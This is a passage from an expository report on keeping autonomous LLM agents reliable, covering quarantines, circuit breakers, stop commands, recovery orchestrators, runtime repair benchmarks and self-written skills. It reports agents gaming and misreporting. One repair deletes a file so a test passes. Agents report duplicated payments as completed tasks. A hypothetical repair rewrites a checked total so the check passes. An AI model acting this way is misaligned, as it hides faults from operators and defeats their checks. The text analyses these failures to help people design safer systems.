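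Nous Research's Hermes Agent also responds when a recurring job fails three times in a row, but it only adds a suggestion to the failure message that the owner fix, pause or remove the job. It does not pause the job itself. It also limits repeated alerts, so a job that keeps failing with the same error sends one message and then a reminder after six hours. The owner of an hourly job would therefore probably see the suggestion after about six hours instead of after the third failure.

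Hermes records a run as failed if it crashes, times out or cannot reach its model. If the agent finishes its turn without doing the work, the scheduler records a success and resets the failure streak, unless the agent puts a failure marker alone on the first line of its response. An agent that mistakes unfinished work for finished work will not write the marker. A job whose output never reaches the owner does not add to the streak either, because Hermes tracks delivery separately from execution.

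By default, Swarms, a framework for building systems of several agents, keeps retrying a scheduled job however often it fails, logging each failure and running the job again at the next interval. A developer can set a maximum number of consecutive errors, after which the job stops with an error that gives the count and the last failure. In one example, the job runs every two seconds with a limit of ten, so it would stop after about 20 seconds if the service it calls went down, whereas a nightly job with the same limit would take ten days to stop.

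These products all count runs of one agent or job. AWS recommends capping retries within each run and also using a circuit breaker shared by all runs. The breaker keeps its count in a fast database that every run can reach, and a policy rejects further retries once the runs reach the shared limit. Without that limit, 200 simultaneous runs with three retries each could send 600 extra calls to an already struggling service, even if every run stayed within its own cap. These limits apply to retries within the service, and the limits on repair attempts are separate.

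### Whether to stop at all

Some developers think a failing agent should be restarted indefinitely. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for agents that run for months in homes, laboratories and factories. A language model writes the agents' code, and an Erlang-style supervisor restarts any that crash, one at a time and with their saved state. After a run of crashes, the delay between restarts grows to minutes and then to as much as an hour, but the supervisor never stops restarting the agent. Kasnesis and colleagues reason that an outage usually passes, while a retired agent stays down until someone notices.

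Suppose the purchase-order database goes down at 11 p.m. and comes back at 2 a.m. With hourly retries, the invoice agent would be working again by 3 a.m. If it had to wait for a person, it would be idle until the office opened at 9 a.m. But if the fault were in the agent's own skill, hourly retries would produce about ten more failures by then. Those failures would do little harm if the agent were only trying to read a file, but they could be expensive if each one were a wrong payment.

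The developers disagree partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind. The agents in the Wactorz demonstration detect people on a camera, count them and switch on a lamp, so repeated failures do little damage. Airtop says it pauses failing agents because an unattended agent can do harm, such as emailing incorrect details or filling a spreadsheet with bad data. Wactorz also doesn't restart an agent whose code does not compile, a fault that waiting cannot fix. Its monitor reports the agent to the user instead. Kasnesis and colleagues support the Wactorz design with one recorded demonstration and do not measure how often restarts or repairs succeed.

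Hourly restarts resemble an open circuit breaker with a one-hour timer, since both make one attempt an hour. But a restarted agent resumes its real work, while the operator of a breaker can choose a harmless trial, such as reading one record from the database.

### Partial failures and the scope of a stop

Brooker, who works on databases at Amazon, objects that circuit breakers can turn a partial failure into a complete one. His example is a database that stores customers in three groups by the first letter of their names (A to H, I to R and S to Z). A surge in requests from customers whose names start with A overloads the first group while the other two keep working. If the breaker opens, customers in the other two groups lose a service that was working for them, and if it stays closed, it has no effect. To block only the calls that would fail, the breaker would have to predict from a call's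 parameters whether it will succeed, and a caller usually does not know enough about how the service works internally to do that.

The invoice agent's quarantine has this defect, because when one supplier changed its number format, the company stopped paying every supplier until the repair was complete. A breaker for each supplier would have held only the affected invoices. *Circuit Breaking*, from the documentation of TChannel (a protocol for calls between services), describes the same remedy. Developers divide a service into parts that can fail independently and give each part its own breaker.

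A narrow breaker counts fewer failures. If a supplier sends one invoice a month, three failures would take three months to accumulate. A fault in the agent's general ability to read invoices might cause one or two failures for each of many suppliers without opening any of their breakers. An operator can cover both cases with a low limit for each supplier and a higher limit for the agent as a whole.

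A related technique, the bulkhead, reserves separate resources for different parts of the work. It is named after the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. If the company runs ten copies of the invoice agent and limits each supplier's invoices to two copies at a time, a supplier whose files make the agent hang can block only two of the ten. A bulkhead limits the damage from the first failure onward, before a breaker has counted enough failures to act.

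A stop can cover anything from one tool to every agent a company runs. If the company blocked only the payment tool, the invoice agent could still read invoices and prepare payments for a person to send. The company could also pause one workflow, such as foreign invoices, or the whole agent. If many agents shared a faulty model version, it might stop all of them. Hermes Agent has a command for a stop this broad, which prevents every scheduled job from starting until the operator lifts it, though a person can still start a job by hand. Brooker's objection is stronger for wider stops, because they halt more work that was going well.

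### Where the count is kept

A failure count kept only in the agent's memory disappears when the agent crashes, so an agent that crashed on every run would never reach a limit of three failures. An agent with write access to its own count could also reset it. The count is therefore safer in the scheduler or another component outside the agent. Slack, for example, put circuit breakers in the software that coordinates its engineers' builds and releases, where they can delay or drop requests to overloaded internal services.

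Hermes Agent's default settings keep this separation for scheduled work. An agent started by the scheduler cannot create, edit or remove scheduled jobs. If an operator turns this restriction off, the agent can manage scheduled jobs as it would in a chat with its owner, which includes resuming paused jobs.

Deciding when to reset the failure count is harder when agents rewrite their own skills. Failures under an old version of a skill are weak evidence about the new one, which is a reason to restart the count. But if every new version reset the count, an agent that revised its skill after every second failure would never reach the limit of three. The scheduler could instead keep the old count until the new version has succeeded on real work.

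### A breaker test on language-model agents

Published tests of circuit breakers on language-model agents are scarce. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes software that checks the work one agent hands to the next against fixed rules, without using a language model. It includes a circuit breaker for agents that fail persistently. In a separate test, the breaker never opened on a healthy sequence of agents and always opened when Elina made one agent fail persistently. Running the failing agent with the breaker cost about 37% less than running it without.

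These results cover the two easiest conditions, an agent that rarely fails and one that nearly always fails. Almost any rule works on both, as the arithmetic for the invoice agent shows. An agent that fails 20% of the time is more difficult, and the test gives no result for it. The saving is also hard to interpret alone, because a breaker saves money whenever it stops work, even correct work. Elina presents the result as a targeted test of one mechanism.

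The breaker caused false alarms in the larger experiment, which ran simulated workflows in six fields, including hospital triage and insurance claims. Elina read the records of all 94 times Maat halted a workflow and found that 35 were false alarms. In 22 of those, the breaker still held a state from earlier trials, which switched Maat to its strictest level of checking. At that level, every value needed a record of its source, but the check looked for these records in only one place and rejected correct work that stored them elsewhere.

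The first version of the paper counted many of these halts as prevented errors. When Elina counted the false alarms as failed work, the workflows with Maat scored lower than those without it in four of the six fields. Elina has since corrected the faults and checked the corrections by replaying saved outputs, but has not reported new live runs. All the runs in the six fields used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results because part of the software is proprietary.

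### Returning to service

An agent can leave quarantine when a timer expires, it passes a trial, or a person releases it. Airtop leaves the decision to a person. TChannel uses a health probe, a test that the service must pass before normal calls resume. A timer alone suits outages, which may end without anyone's help, but an agent with a broken skill will return to service with the skill still broken.

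The invoice agent returned to service after it read five invoices correctly, which is a weak test for an intermittent fault. An agent that still failed on 20% of its invoices would pass about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Requiring 14 correct invoices in a row would bring that chance below 5%. The trial must also include the kind of work that failed, because the old skill would also have read five invoices in the English number format correctly.

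Work accumulates during a quarantine, and the operator has to decide what to do with it. By default, the Hermes scheduler runs a recurring job once after the owner resumes it if the job missed one or more runs while paused. One run is enough for an agent that works through a queue of invoices, but a job that writes a separate report for each day would leave the missed days without reports. Starting every missed run at once would put the agent's heaviest load on a repair that has passed only a short trial.

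### Orders to stop that do not stop the agent

Pausing a scheduled job does not stop a run already in progress. In Hermes Agent, the run continues until it finishes or reaches a time limit, even if the owner pauses every job. The owner needs a separate command to cancel it. Nous Research describes this cancellation as a request, which takes effect when the run next checks for it. The agent may complete another action before then, and cancelling does not undo actions it has already taken.

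A time limit may also fail to stop an agent in a loop. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, scheduled agents are stopped by default after 600 seconds without activity. An agent that keeps calling tools or producing text can therefore run for hours, even if every call repeats the last one. Scripts that run before an agent starts have a fixed limit, one hour by default. When a script exceeds it, the scheduler tries to kill the script and every process it started, but Nous Research does not guarantee that this will stop them all.

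Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that runs could still complete actions after a cancellation or timeout in the frameworks it tested. A warning is weaker still. Wang's *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) found that warnings stop little unless the software is forced to halt when one appears. The Hermes message that suggests pausing a job is this kind of warning, because the job keeps running if nobody reads the message.

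If an agent can move money, the company would do better to block its payments as well as stop the agent. It could withdraw the invoice agent's payment permission when the quarantine begins, so that the bank refuses any instruction from a process that is still running. The bank may already have accepted some payments just before the stop, and the queue may still list those invoices as unpaid. Someone has to compare the bank's records with the queue before the agent returns, so that it doesn't pay them again.

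## Repairing a fault while the agent runs

The control code can handle many faults during the task, so the agent can keep running without a quarantine. The simplest method is to repeat the failed step, and many programs do only that.

### When a retry is the wrong repair

A retry works if the cause of the fault goes away by itself, as when a busy supplier database causes a timeout. It doesn't help with an invalid argument, such as a date in a format the database doesn't accept. If the database returns last week's cached copy of a purchase order, a second request will probably return the same copy. And if the agent plans to pay invoices before matching them to orders, every call may succeed, so there is no failed call to retry.

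*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) calls it recovery mismatch when the recovery action does not address the cause of the failure, as here. Replanning the whole task after every failure can also be a mismatch. It would probably correct the rejected date eventually, but the agent might repeat twenty correct steps to fix one argument.

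### The self-healing orchestrator

Suresh Babu and Agrawal propose an orchestrator, a layer of control code that watches the agent and chooses a response to each failure. It follows these steps:

1. Detect a signal that something is wrong, such as a timeout, a rejected argument, a repeated action or two sources that disagree.
2. Infer the class of failure from the signal and the state of the task.
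3. Choose a recovery action that the remaining budget allows.
4. Apply the action and verify the result. If the verifier rejects it, treat the rejection as a new signal.
5. Record the signal, the inferred class, the action, the verifier's result and the remaining budget in a trace.

The orchestrator has to infer the fault's class because different faults can produce the same signal. If an invoice total doesn't match the purchase order, the agent may have misread the invoice, or it may have an old copy of the order. Fetching the order again would help only if the copy is old. A wrong inference uses part of the budget without repairing anything.

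The orchestrator can choose among eight actions:

- retry the call, usually after a wait
- repair the arguments or the format of the output
- substitute another tool that does the same job
- refresh the data, if necessary from another source
- replan the current step or the whole task
- degrade, which means returning a partial result and saying what is missing
- escalate to a stronger model or a person
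- terminate the task

Suresh Babu and Agrawal write the choice as a formula:

R = π(S, x, C, B)

The policy π selects the recovery action R based on the state of the task (S), the signal (x), the inferred failure class (C) and the remaining recovery budget (B). In the experiments, the policy is a fixed set of rules that starts with local repairs that use few resources. It corrects a bad argument before trying a new plan, and it escalates or stops only when local repairs have failed or the budget has run out.

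The recovery budget limits the number of attempts, time, cost and recovery depth. Suresh Babu and Agrawal don't define depth further, but it presumably limits repairs started inside other repairs. The version they built has six counters instead, for retries, replans, tool substitutions, switches to another model, time and cost. Both failed and successful repairs use up the budget.

### Results with injected faults

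Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested the orchestrator on 100 artificial tasks, such as looking up orders and resolving contradictions between documents. They injected seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, malformed output and stale data. The chance of a fault at each eligible tool call ranged from zero to 50%. The main experiment ran every task with five methods, six fault rates and three random seeds, for a total of 9,000 runs. In a separate experiment, three of the methods had the same number of recovery attempts, at fault rates of 20% and 40%. The table shows the share of tasks each method completed correctly.

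| Condition | Self-healing | Retry only | Full replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fault rates | 98.8% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| Fault rates of 40% and 50% | 97.3% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| One recovery attempt | 94.0% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| Five recovery attempts | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

The choice of action matters most when the agent has few attempts. With five attempts, it makes almost no difference, so a diagnosis adds little when an operator can safely retry many times. Self-healing needed an average of 3.25 calls per task, counting calls to tools, models and the verifier, compared with 2.24 for retrying and 3.63 for replanning.

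Suresh Babu and Agrawal then removed one part of the orchestrator at a time. Without the classifier, success fell from 99.3% to 95.7%, and it fell by the same amount when they kept the classifier but removed the targeted actions. These faults produced visible errors, so removing the verifier changed nothing except the number of calls, which dropped by one per task. Small differences in these figures mean little, since the full orchestrator scored 98.8% in the main experiment and 99.3% here, even though leaving out the fault-free runs should have made this test harder.

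The verifier did help when a tool returned a wrong but plausible answer, cutting the orchestrator's silent failure rate from 17.6% to zero. However, it checked answers against success criteria that Suresh Babu and Agrawal had written for each task. Operators rarely have such criteria for live work, so the result shows what a nearly perfect checker could achieve.

In a smaller test, a live language model chose the tools, wrote their arguments and composed the answers. Retrying, replanning and self-healing all completed every task in 90 runs, so the test could not show which works best. In another 60 runs, the success rate was 96.7% without the verifier and 100% with it, a difference of one run.

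The benchmark hardly tests the argument about recovery mismatch. Retrying alone succeeded in 73.1% of runs with stale data but only 62.9% of runs with a timeout, the reverse of what the argument implies. This is probably because the software draws faults again for each recovery attempt, so a second request can return current data. A real cache might keep returning the old copy, so targeted repair could have a larger advantage in practice than in the benchmark.

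Other conditions favour the orchestrator. Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the rules for responding to them, so each kind of fault had a prepared response. The experiment does not show what happens when a fault fits no class, or when a tool behaves differently from one call to the next. The tools they list only look things up or calculate, so a mistaken retry could not send a second payment.

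### Repairing crashed programs

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, tested repairs on real errors rather than ones designed for the test. Their benchmark, HealBench, contains 265 runtime errors from 18 open-source projects, including the data-analysis library pandas. The errors come from ordinary programs, but an agent's tools and control code can crash in the same way.

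In HealBench, a program pauses when it crashes, and a coding agent receives the error message, the local variables and the surrounding code. Most of the agents tested could also read the project's other files and inspect values in the paused program. The agent then writes a few lines of code that run inside the paused program and change its state, for example by filling in a missing value. The source files don't change. The program continues after the statement that failed, so if that statement was a loop, the program may skip the rest of the loop.

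The best combination was OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6-Terra. The program completed the operation being tested after 101 of the 265 errors (38.11%) and passed the test after 76 (28.68%), so about a quarter of the programs that completed the operation failed the test. Other combinations of agent and model passed between 4.91% and 25.28% of the tests. Success also varied by project. Codex with the same model passed 80% of the tests for the web-crawling tool Scrapy but only 11.25% for the numerical library NumPy.

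These rates are not directly comparable with the orchestrator's 98.8%, which includes runs without a fault. HealBench also leaves out some difficult errors. Tan and colleagues started with 22,341 candidates and removed duplicates, test assertions, environment problems and crashes after which the program could not continue. They ran each combination only once. Even so, the results suggest that repairing an unfamiliar error is much harder than choosing a response to a known one.

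### Lessons from earlier recoveries

An agent that repairs the same fault every night could save time by remembering what worked. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stores such lessons but shows them to the agent only when a similar failure occurs. The monitor examines the agent's current action and last five steps. If the action is invalid, it asks the agent for a corrected one. If the agent is stuck or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, the monitor identifies the type of failure, retrieves up to five matching lessons and uses them to guide the next step. It then watches for up to ten more steps and stores a new lesson only if it judges that the agent has recovered.

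Ji and colleagues compared Sentry with four other monitors, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B throughout. The scores below are averages over five runs, and the best competing monitor differs from row to row.

| Benchmark and measure | Agent alone | Best other monitor | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping), average reward | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), checks passed | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
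| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs), issues resolved | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (recorded web tasks), steps completed | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

The average gain over the best other monitor is 37%. Ji and colleagues also measured the effect of Sentry's guidance more directly. They copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to intervene for a behavioural failure, then continued each run with and without the guidance. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with guidance and 33.5% without it. Guidance led to a better final score in 74 cases, a worse score in 25 and the same score in 101.

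Unneeded advice makes the agent perform worse. When Sentry gave guidance at every check, whether or not it had found a failure, the WebShop score fell to 0.136, below that of the agent alone. In another test, showing the agent the whole collection of lessons at all times reduced the score from 0.364 to 0.296, even though Sentry still supplied the relevant lessons after a failure. Lessons from unsuccessful repairs also hurt performance. The WebShop score fell from 0.468 to 0.343 when Sentry stored lessons without checking that the agent had recovered.

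Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. It added 7 seconds per task on WebShop and 46 on Mind2Web Replay, but saved 32 seconds on SWE-bench Lite and 46 on AppWorld, probably because agents spent less time stuck. Sentry was tested with only two models, both weaker than the best of 2026. The same model did the task, diagnosed the failures and judged the recoveries. Human reviewers agreed with its recovery judgments in 81.8% of 99 cases, so some of the stored lessons probably came from repairs that had not worked.

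Developers can also train recovery into the model. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 examples of tool failures and recoveries. When an error occurs, the trained agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery recorded for it. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the agent recovered from 89.7% of failures, compared with 76.3% for the best alternative method and 23.8% for the model without fine-tuning. Without the lookup, the trained model recovered from only 61.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly measure how closely the agent's recoveries resemble GPT-5's.

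### Retries that overload a service

A retry costs the agent little, but it adds work for a service that may already be struggling. Suppose a service can handle 100 calls a minute and normally receives 80. A brief fault makes half of all attempts fail, and each caller retries up to three times. The service then receives

80 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 150 calls a minute

which is more than it can handle. Calls that would have succeeded begin to time out, and their callers retry too.

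Retries also multiply when several layers retry independently. If the library that contacts the service makes three attempts per call, the control code runs each call three times, and the model tries the step three times, one failing step can send 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. A recovery budget that counts only the model's attempts would record three. The budget therefore has to count attempts in every layer, or only one layer should retry.

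Suresh Babu and Agrawal give runaway retries as one reason for a recovery budget. Their experiment can't show whether the budget prevents overload, because the injected faults don't depend on how many calls a tool receives. Limiting the total number of calls across many tasks also requires a shared circuit breaker, as AWS recommends.

### Actions carried out twice

If an agent's request to pay a supplier times out, the bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment but failed to deliver the confirmation. An agent that simply retries could pay the supplier twice. A safer agent checks the account first and sends the payment again only if the original is missing.

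*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how well agents handle this uncertainty in 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models. The tasks included charging customers, sending emails and publishing posts. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

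Checking does not help if the original request is still on its way. The invoice agent would look at the account, find no payment and send a second request, and the bank would then process both. In this situation, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that no method based only on checking can avoid the problem unless the delay has a known limit. Until a delayed request arrives, it looks the same to the agent as a lost one, so a rule that makes the agent resend lost requests will also make it resend delayed ones.

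The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with a request and repeats with every retry so that the service carries out the request only once. When Li made keys available for every action that changed something, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

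How the software builds the key therefore matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that combines keys with a check of the outside system before each retry. The software computes the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and the time period. It keeps the same key throughout one call, but an agent that restarted an hour later and computed the key again could get a different one. The invoice agent's key should instead depend on the supplier and the invoice number, which stay the same after a restart. The bank must also support such keys.

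An operator can't rely on the agent to report a duplicated action, because in 90% of the runs with one, the agent reported the task as completed. When Li's client software retried failed calls without notifying the agent, the share of tasks completed with every action carried out exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### Repairs that hide the error

A program can stop reporting an error even though the fault is still there. Tan and colleagues describe a repair to the web browser qutebrowser, which had failed to read its ad-blocking cache file. The developers' own fix reports the error and keeps the file. One coding agent's repair deleted the file before reporting the error, but still passed the test, which checked only the error message. A repair can also affect later work. Turning on the image library Pillow's option to load incomplete images gets a program past a damaged file, but Pillow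 then skips some of its checks on later images too.

The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. When it misread 1.250,00 euros as 1.25, the comparison with the purchase order failed. Suppose a coding agent had then repaired the running program, with instructions to keep it going. The coding agent might have replaced the expected total from the purchase order with the total the invoice agent had just read. The comparison would then have checked 1.25 against 1.25 and passed. The invoice agent would have paid the supplier 1.25 euros, and the log would have shown a successful recovery.

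If the repair had also applied to the supplier's other two invoices, the failure count would have stayed at zero and the company would never have quarantined the agent. To find the mistake, the verifier would have needed to reread the purchase order from the database, where the repair had not changed it, as well as check that the program had resumed. If the agent cannot establish the right total, it should leave the error in place and set the invoice aside for a person.

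Tan and colleagues designed HealGuard to block repairs that could affect sensitive operations. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting a file or running a security check. HealGuard marks every value that a repair changes and analyses the code to see whether a marked value could reach one of those operations. If it finds that one could, it rejects the repair and lets the original error stand, although it doesn't undo changes the repair has already made. If the analysis is inconclusive, the program continues, and HealGuard checks each protected operation just before it runs, blocking any that it can't show to be unaffected by the repair.

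In 684 constructed cases, HealGuard blocked all 342 unsafe repairs but also 234 of the 342 safe ones (68.42%). It was less strict on recorded repairs. Of 265 runs that people had reviewed, it flagged all 17 unsafe ones and 49 others. It also flagged 95 of the 545 HealBench runs that had passed their tests (17.4%), though nobody established how many of those were unsafe. These figures come from simulated cases and saved records, so they don't show that HealGuard would stop a harmful operation in a live program.

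HealGuard's rules would have blocked the false repair if the company had listed the purchase-order comparison as a protected operation, because the repair changed the expected total. If the company had also protected payments, the rules would have blocked the correct repair too, because it changes the total the agent pays. HealGuard checks whether a repair can influence a payment, but someone still has to decide whether the new amount is right.

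## How agents write and revise their own skills

A repair made inside a running program is lost when the program ends, so the same fault can return in the next run. To prevent this, the agent has to store what it learned where later runs will read it. Many current systems store it as a skill.

### The skill-writing loop

Systems that write their own skills differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

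1. The agent runs tasks.
2. The control code records the trajectories and, where it is known, the outcome of each task.
3. A language model reads the trajectories and distils a lesson, such as a procedure that worked or a mistake to avoid.
4. The model writes a new skill or patches an old one.
5. In later runs, the agent loads the skill when a task matches its description.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to an update:

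S ← E(S, H)

S is the set of skills, H is the recent experience, and E is the component that rewrites skills. On the Monday when the supplier changed its number format, S included the invoice-reading skill, H was the three failed trajectories, and E was the diagnostic run. E is usually a language model with its own instructions, and is often the same model that did the task. In most of these systems, E stays fixed.

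The old skills are an input to E because many updates are revisions. The invoice skill might have looked like this before the failure:

```
READ A SUPPLIER INVOICE
When to use: a new invoice arrives.
1. Find the supplier, due date, line items and total.
2. Read every amount with the full stop as the decimal mark.
3. Return the supplier, due date and total.
```

After the update, it might look like this:

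```
READ A SUPPLIER INVOICE
When to use: a new invoice arrives.
1. Find the supplier, due date, line items and total.
2. Read the amounts with the full stop as the decimal mark,
   then again with the comma.
3. Keep the reading in which the line items add up to the total.
4. Return the supplier, due date and total.
Pitfall: if both readings add up, or neither does, set the
invoice aside, because the number format is uncertain.
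```

The pitfall matters because two items of 1.000,00 and 2.000,00 euros add up to 3.000,00 in either format. The new text also leaves out the supplier's name and the date of the failure. A rule about one supplier would not help with the next one that uses commas. Nous Research gives Hermes Agent similar guidance, asking for "lessons, not logs", meaning a general rule with a brief reason and no account of the incident.

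### From Voyager to whole harnesses

Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, set its own tasks and wrote a program for each. Once a program had completed its task, Voyager stored the program as a skill for later use. ExpeL (2023) compared successful and failed attempts and wrote general lessons in plain language. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracted routines that recurred across tasks on websites and replaced details such as a product name with placeholders.

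Agentic Context Engineering (ACE, 2025) keeps a playbook of strategies that the model reads while it works. It adds and edits individual entries, because a model that repeatedly rewrites a long text tends to lose details. SkillOpt, one of the methods that *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares, edits a single skill document and changes existing text only if the passage to be edited occurs exactly once, which prevents edits in the wrong place.

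*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) extends the loop from skills to the whole harness. Its system keeps seven types of component in separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that manages context, execution and recovery), skills, sub-agent settings, and long-term memory. The harness starts with one tool, which runs shell commands, so any gain must come from what the system adds.

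In each round, a coding agent attempts every task at least twice. A second agent analyses the trajectories, and a third edits the files. For each edit, the third agent records the failure that prompted it, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break. After the next round, the software compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work. The editing agent cannot change the model, its reasoning budget or the benchmark's verifier.

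The agent was much better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. It predicted 51.4% of the tasks that began to pass, compared with 10.6% for random guesses, but only 11.1% of the tasks that began to fail, compared with 5.4% for random guesses. An operator therefore cannot rely on the agent's own predictions to catch a harmful edit.

Lin and colleagues also put individual parts of the final harness, each on its own, into the starting harness, which had solved 69.7% of the tasks. The long-term memory, with 12 specific lessons, raised this to 75.3%. The new tool code raised it to 73.0% and the middleware to 71.9%. The new system prompt, 79 lines of general working rules, lowered it to 67.4%. The comparison did not test skills separately, but it suggests that specific lessons and working code help more than general advice.

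### OpenSkill's self-made tests

A new agent may have no past runs to learn from and no test that marks its work. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, describe a system that starts with only a task description and the environment in which the task runs. It works as follows:

1. The agent searches documentation, code repositories and the web for knowledge about the task. It also looks for facts that could confirm a result, such as the number of rows in a public dataset.
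2. It writes between one and four skills for the task.
3. A separate model session turns the confirming facts into tests.
4. The agent tries the task with the skills. If a test fails, a diagnosis identifies either a mistake in the skill or a gap in the agent's knowledge, and the agent revises the skills. A gap leads to another search.
5. The loop ends when every test passes or after three rounds of revision.

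Yan and colleagues hid the benchmark's tests until the final evaluation and filtered the agent's searches so that it would not find the answers. On SkillsBench, which covers 11 fields from software to health, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 25.5% without skills, 34.7% with the best competing method, 43.6% with OpenSkill and 44.5% with skills written by people. In manufacturing, it scored zero with OpenSkill and 46.7% with the human-written skills, so searching the web did not always replace expertise. OpenSkill's gains over no skills were smaller on two other benchmarks, between 1.1 and 7.3 points.

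The self-made tests are much less reliable than the final scores suggest. In 84 cases, their results matched those of the hidden tests 60.7% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right 51.2% of the time. Work that passed the self-made tests received no credit on the hidden tests in 43% of cases.

Revising skills against self-made tests can make them worse. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% without skills, 82.7% with skills revised for up to three rounds, and 78.0% with skills revised for up to ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, meaning that the skills came to fit the tests instead of the task.

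### What the benchmark gains measure

*PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains. In PILOT, a supervisor model follows a worker model through a task and can redirect it, stop it, or write skills before the task is over. Other systems write skills only after the run has ended, too late to help with that task.

The table compares PILOT's results with those of the other two systems. The first score is for the starting harness, or for the agent without skills.

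| System and model | Before | After | Tasks behind the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Harness Engineering, GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 77.0% | The 89 tasks used for learning |
| The same harness on SWE-bench-verified | 75.2% | 75.6% | 500 tasks not used for learning |
| PILOT, GLM-5.1 | 66.3% | 80.9% | The 89 tasks used for learning |
| PILOT, Kimi-K2.6 | 68.5% | 80.9% | The 89 tasks used for learning |
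| OpenSkill, Opus 4.6 | 25.5% | 43.6% | The tasks the skills were written for |
| OpenSkill, GPT 5.2 | 25.0% | 42.1% | The tasks the skills were written for |

PILOT's gains of 14.6 and 12.4 points come from repeating the same 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark for 20 rounds after the first. The models could not see the benchmark's verdicts while they worked, but after each round, only new skills and memories from runs that passed the verifier were kept. A skill from a successful run can contain much of the solution to that task, so the result shows how well PILOT repeats tasks it has already attempted.

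Each gain is also the difference between the first round and the best one, which would be higher by luck even if nothing had improved. Under the same procedure with GLM-5.1, the best rounds of two other harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, were 7.9 and 2.3 points above their first. Luck could have raised those figures too, so it probably explains only part of PILOT's 14.6 points. PILOT also became cheaper to run, because its average output per task fell by 42.9% with GLM-5.1 and 47.4% with Kimi-K2.6. That saving would be valuable on repeated work, such as a nightly batch of invoices.

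Agentic Harness Engineering reports a much smaller gain on new tasks than on the tasks used for learning. On the learning tasks, the best of its ten rounds scored 7.3 points above the starting harness. On SWE-bench-verified, a set of software bugs, the gain was 0.4 points, or two tasks in 500, though the evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens. The evolved harness also improved the scores of models from three other vendors on the original tasks, by 5.1 to 10.1 points.

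Other skills have transferred better. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) tests SkillPivot, a method that looks for the point where a run went wrong and revises the skills accordingly. After it learned from four of six groups of tasks, the average score rose from 53.18 to 58.05. Scores on those four groups rose by 5 to 8 points. Of the two groups it had not learned from, one improved by about 3 points and the other hardly at all.

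OpenSkill's design does not test whether skills transfer between tasks, because the agent wrote a separate set of skills for each task and then attempted that task. Doing the same amount of research before any difficult task could improve an agent's performance, whether or not it kept the skills. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that the gains from this kind of adaptation were modest and varied by method.

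A deployed agent also has no answer key to mark its runs right or wrong. PILOT could discard lessons from failed runs because the benchmark identified which runs had failed. In deployment, a silent failure looks like a success, so the agent may save the faulty procedure as a skill and repeat the mistake on similar tasks. If an agent succeeded about as often as OpenSkill and saved a skill whenever its work passed equally unreliable tests, roughly four in ten of those skills would come from failed runs. Sentry's performance fell when it stored lessons without checking that the agent had recovered.

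A coding agent can use a project's existing tests as a partial substitute for an answer key, much as the invoice agent uses purchase orders. An agent that answers customers may have only complaints, which arrive late and cover only the mistakes customers notice.

### Skill writing in Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent writes skills during everyday use, without a benchmark to score its work. Its system prompt includes an instruction to save any non-trivial procedure it may need again. According to Nous Research, this applies when the agent has worked out a procedure with several steps, when it has found a way past errors or dead ends, or when the user has corrected its approach.

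The agent manages skills with one tool, whose main actions are create, patch and delete. A patch normally replaces a single passage of an existing skill, which takes fewer tokens than resending the whole file, but it can also rewrite the entire skill. Other actions add or remove supporting files, such as scripts and reference notes.

Roughly once every ten turns, Hermes also reviews its work in the background after a turn, and this review can create or change skills. By default, the agent makes all these changes without approval. A program checks the form of a new skill and warns if, for example, the skill contains many incident numbers or is longer than about 24,000 characters, but the warning never blocks the change.

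The background review can edit any skill it has learned something about, including skills that people wrote by hand or installed from elsewhere. *Curator*, Nous Research's documentation for Hermes Agent's maintenance program, explains that this puts a lesson in the skill that governs the task. But a procedure the finance department wrote carefully could also change overnight. Pinning a skill protects it from deletion but not from these edits.

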